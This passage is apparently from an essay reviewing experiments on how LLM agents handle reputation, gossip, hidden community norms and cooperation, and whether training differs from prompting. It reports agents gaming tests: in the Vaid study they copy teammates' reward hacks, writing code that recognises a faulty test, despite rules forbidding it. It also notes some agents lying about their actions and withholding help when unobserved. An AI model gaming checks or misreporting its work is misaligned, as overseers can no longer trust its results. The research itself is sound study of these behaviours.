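The researchers described each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and told it to maximise its own payoff. In a version where both players act at once, the prompt adds that other agents' welfare "carries no intrinsic weight". An agent has to behave strategically to follow these instructions, so if it refuses to help when nobody will hear about it, it is doing what it was told.

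The prompt also gave the agents the idea of reputation. In it, the researchers told donors that the recipient's message would be visible to all future agents. They invited recipients to use the log to judge whether the donor was trustworthy, and told them that their message might affect how others treated the donor. The researchers write that their instructions do not prescribe reputation tracking. This is true of the goal they set, but the rest of the prompt comes close to prescribing it.

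The agents still had to work out whether a good reputation was worth the sacrifice, and the stronger ones could. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning and o4-mini cooperated 100 per cent of the time even after the researchers removed the advice on how to find an equilibrium.

The "endless" games also stopped after 36 rounds and differed from the others only in what the researchers had told the agents about the ending. The discount factor was likewise only a number in the prompt, because the models received no reward during the experiment and learned nothing that lasted beyond it. So the results show that the models can reason correctly about a reputation system described in a prompt.

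### Strategies passed down to new agents

An earlier experiment gave the agents less information about reputation and added something like natural selection. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents each write a strategy and then play 12 rounds. A donor could give away any amount, and the recipient received double. Before deciding, the donor saw what share the recipient had given when it was last a donor, what share the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on, for up to three rounds. No pair met twice, and the agents did not know when the game would end.

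The richer half of the agents then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations. The language model never changed, so selection acted only on the written strategies.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three of the five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of its resources in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This resembles the tipping points among Q-learners, but five runs are too few to establish one. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in some runs before collapsing, and with GPT-4o it fell slightly in all five.

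The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by giving 40 per cent and then match the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent started with 62 per cent, based its later gifts mainly on the recipient's last donation, and gave much less to anyone who had given less than 24 per cent.

Something other than selection may have made the agents more generous. Vallinder and Hughes asked each new agent to modify the survivors' advice, so generosity would rise if the model tended to make such advice a little kinder, even if kindness brought no advantage. They noticed that new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Separating the two explanations requires a comparison without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes one, and also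 withholds the market's rules from its agents so that they cannot work out a good strategy by reasoning alone.

Vallinder and Hughes explained the game to their agents and told them to finish with as many units as possible, but did not mention reputation. The agents themselves thought of rewarding generous partners, although the prompt's long description of what they would learn about each partner's past was a strong hint.

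*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025; "MAS" means multi-agent system) leaves less for the models to invent. Each agent has a database that stores its own reputation and those of its peers, and the network of who deals with whom changes as reputations change. According to *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, the designers also include some altruistic agents from the start. Such a system can show that models are able to use reputations, but the designers supplied the idea of reputation and some of the altruism.

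### Learning an unfamiliar community's rules

A newcomer who understands praise and blame in general must still learn what a particular community blames people for. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. It placed a newcomer among other agents in a simple grid world laid out as a place such as a café, bank or library. The newcomer had an errand, such as reaching the counter and then leaving.

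The community also had a hidden norm, one of 50 that the researchers had invented. For example, everyone might have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns or queue in a zigzag. The norms were arbitrary, like the harmless-berry taboo in Köster and colleagues' game, so a model couldn't rely on customs it had read about. Breaking a norm put a red cross on the offender for one step and took away 20 points, twice the reward for completing a goal.

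The newcomer spends 200 steps in the community, acting and watching, and keeps updating its guess about the norm. The researchers then freeze the guess and test the newcomer in fresh episodes, in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. The table shows how often newcomers completed the errand without any violations.

| Newcomer | Same layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
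| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it knew the norm, so it could mostly follow these norms but often failed to discover them.

The human figure counts only the best attempt at each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the norms were learnable. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt had an independent 41 per cent chance of success, the best of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The average person could therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5, so the figure does not show that people are far ahead.

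### Whose mistakes the models learned from

Models improved their guesses most after breaking the norm themselves, less after seeing others break it, and hardly at all after seeing others obey it. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly decided that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It saw others break this rule 173 times without punishment, but gave it up only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

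This matters for reputation because much of what people learn from gossip is about other people's mistakes. A villager who could learn only from being punished herself would offend many neighbours.

But the design of the test may explain part of the failure. In the prompts that Li and colleagues print, a newcomer's own punishments appear in the text, but other agents' punishments appear only as red crosses in the picture. The newcomer's memory covers its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps on which it was punished. It has no similar record of other agents' punishments, so it soon loses any that it doesn't mention in its notes. A fairer comparison would record both kinds of punishment in the same way.

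Li and colleagues also told the models that a norm might apply, that violations would lose them 20 points and that their task was to infer the norm. So the test measures whether models can learn a norm when given a reason to, but not whether they would take it into account otherwise. It doesn't involve reputation either, since nobody treats the newcomer differently after its red cross disappears.

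### What training on norms changed

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, using reinforcement learning. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never completed an errand without a violation. The most successful method rewarded the model both for choosing permitted actions and for judging whether another agent's action broke the norm. It raised the model's success rate to 13.7 per cent, or 7 of 51 test episodes. Training on judgments alone left the success rate at zero.

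Training on both tasks raised the model's accuracy at judging whether another agent's move was a violation from 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, to 84 per cent. Yet when it entered a community with an unfamiliar norm, it still hardly revised its beliefs after seeing others punished. The model had practised on single decisions taken from longer episodes, and this skill did not carry over well to learning a norm over 200 steps.

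A second training experiment shows a risk of adding punishment to an environment. Li and colleagues trained a simple network from scratch for each norm, for a million steps. Networks trained without penalties completed nearly all their goals in the familiar layout but usually broke the norm. When the researchers added penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed only 11 to 16 per cent of their goals and spent more than half their steps waiting. The share of errands they finished without a violation rose only from 7–9 to 8–13 per cent. The networks apparently learned to avoid moving in general, but not which moves the community objected to.

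### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that work in teams can also learn bad conduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that required a wrong answer. Correct code failed this test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned that answer. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete honestly.

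In most experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, each usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table gives results from several of them, all run with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates or record | 7% |
| An empty record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
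| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

Rejection reduced copying but did not stop it. Even when the audit note made both the offence and its punishment public, two-thirds of the agents copied the cheat. Seeing somebody punished would probably have had more effect on a Ju/'hoansi camp.

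Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why the label made such a difference and why agents often cited the acceptance when they explained their choice. The cheat may also supply a method, since honest code always failed and the teammate's code worked. That would explain why many agents copied cheats that had been rejected. Both explanations seem necessary to account for the results.

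Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw six neighbours' work and nothing was labelled. Vaid planted one persistent cheat in each network. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The habit lasted longer within a single conversation. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted on one problem cheated on the next problem 70 per cent of the time, even with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

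Warnings worked well if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. In groups with one cheat and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The agents had nothing to gain by heeding a teammate, so their response looks a little like respect for a norm. However, the warning also pointed out the faulty test and repeated the rule, so it may only have reminded them of their instructions.

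### Knowledge without concern

These results could mean that language models have no concern for reputation or norms. Most stopped helping when no one would hear about it, some lied about what they had done, and many copied forms of cheating that their instructions forbade. The results could also mean that the models understand how reputations and norms work and respond to whatever incentives they are given. The table shows why it is hard to tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

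| Study | Goal in the prompt | What the prompt gave away |
|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Maximise your own payoff | The game, the public log and its possible effect on later treatment |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Finish with the most units | The game and partners' recent conduct |
| Li and colleagues | Complete an errand and avoid penalties | That a hidden norm might apply |
| Vaid | Solve the problem without cheating | The rule itself |

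The donation games fit the second reading best. DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning went from never helping to always helping when gossip became available, so it must already have learned the value of a good reputation. The games provide little evidence about whether the agents care about others, because the prompt told them to be selfish.

Vaid's experiments are better evidence for the first reading, because the agents were all told not to cheat and were never told to be selfish. But Vaid cites research showing that people, who grew up with reputations to protect, also break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. The agents may even be imitating this human behaviour.

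The models also differed too much for a single missing pressure to explain the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the gap between models. Their ranking might not hold elsewhere, since he also cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Claim 3 holds only if the missing traits result from missing reputational pressure, and none of these studies varied how much of that pressure the models faced in training.

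Both readings can also be true. A model might understand reputation thoroughly without caring about its own, much like the Zurich students who helped in public and never in private.

### Why prompting cannot replace training

A prompt gives a model information without changing the model. When an agent reads that a bad name will lose it 5 units a round and decides to help, it is using abilities it already had, and it may stop helping if that sentence is removed. Training changes the network itself, so a disposition to help that came from training could affect the agent's behaviour even when nobody had mentioned reputation.

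Prompted behaviour also doesn't show what such training would strengthen. An agent may help to gain later benefits, to be well regarded or because it was instructed to, and a reward for helping would not distinguish between these reasons. Failure under prompting is equally hard to interpret, because a model that ignores a teammate's punishment might learn to pay attention to it if its own reward repeatedly depended on doing so.

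Li and colleagues went further than prompting by fine-tuning a model, but they trained it to recognise norms, without partners who remembered what it had done. Hidden-role games include such partners, but they also reward successful deception. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* suggests using reinforcement learning to see whether agents can develop their own conventions for gossip, which would also make them less dependent on the text they were trained on.

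To test claim 4 directly on language models, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks and rewards, but only one copy would have partners who could recognise it and warn others about it. They would then put both copies in situations where nobody was watching and the prompt mentioned neither reputation nor self-interest. Both copies would have been pretrained on the same novels and court reports, so any difference in their behaviour would have to come from the later training.
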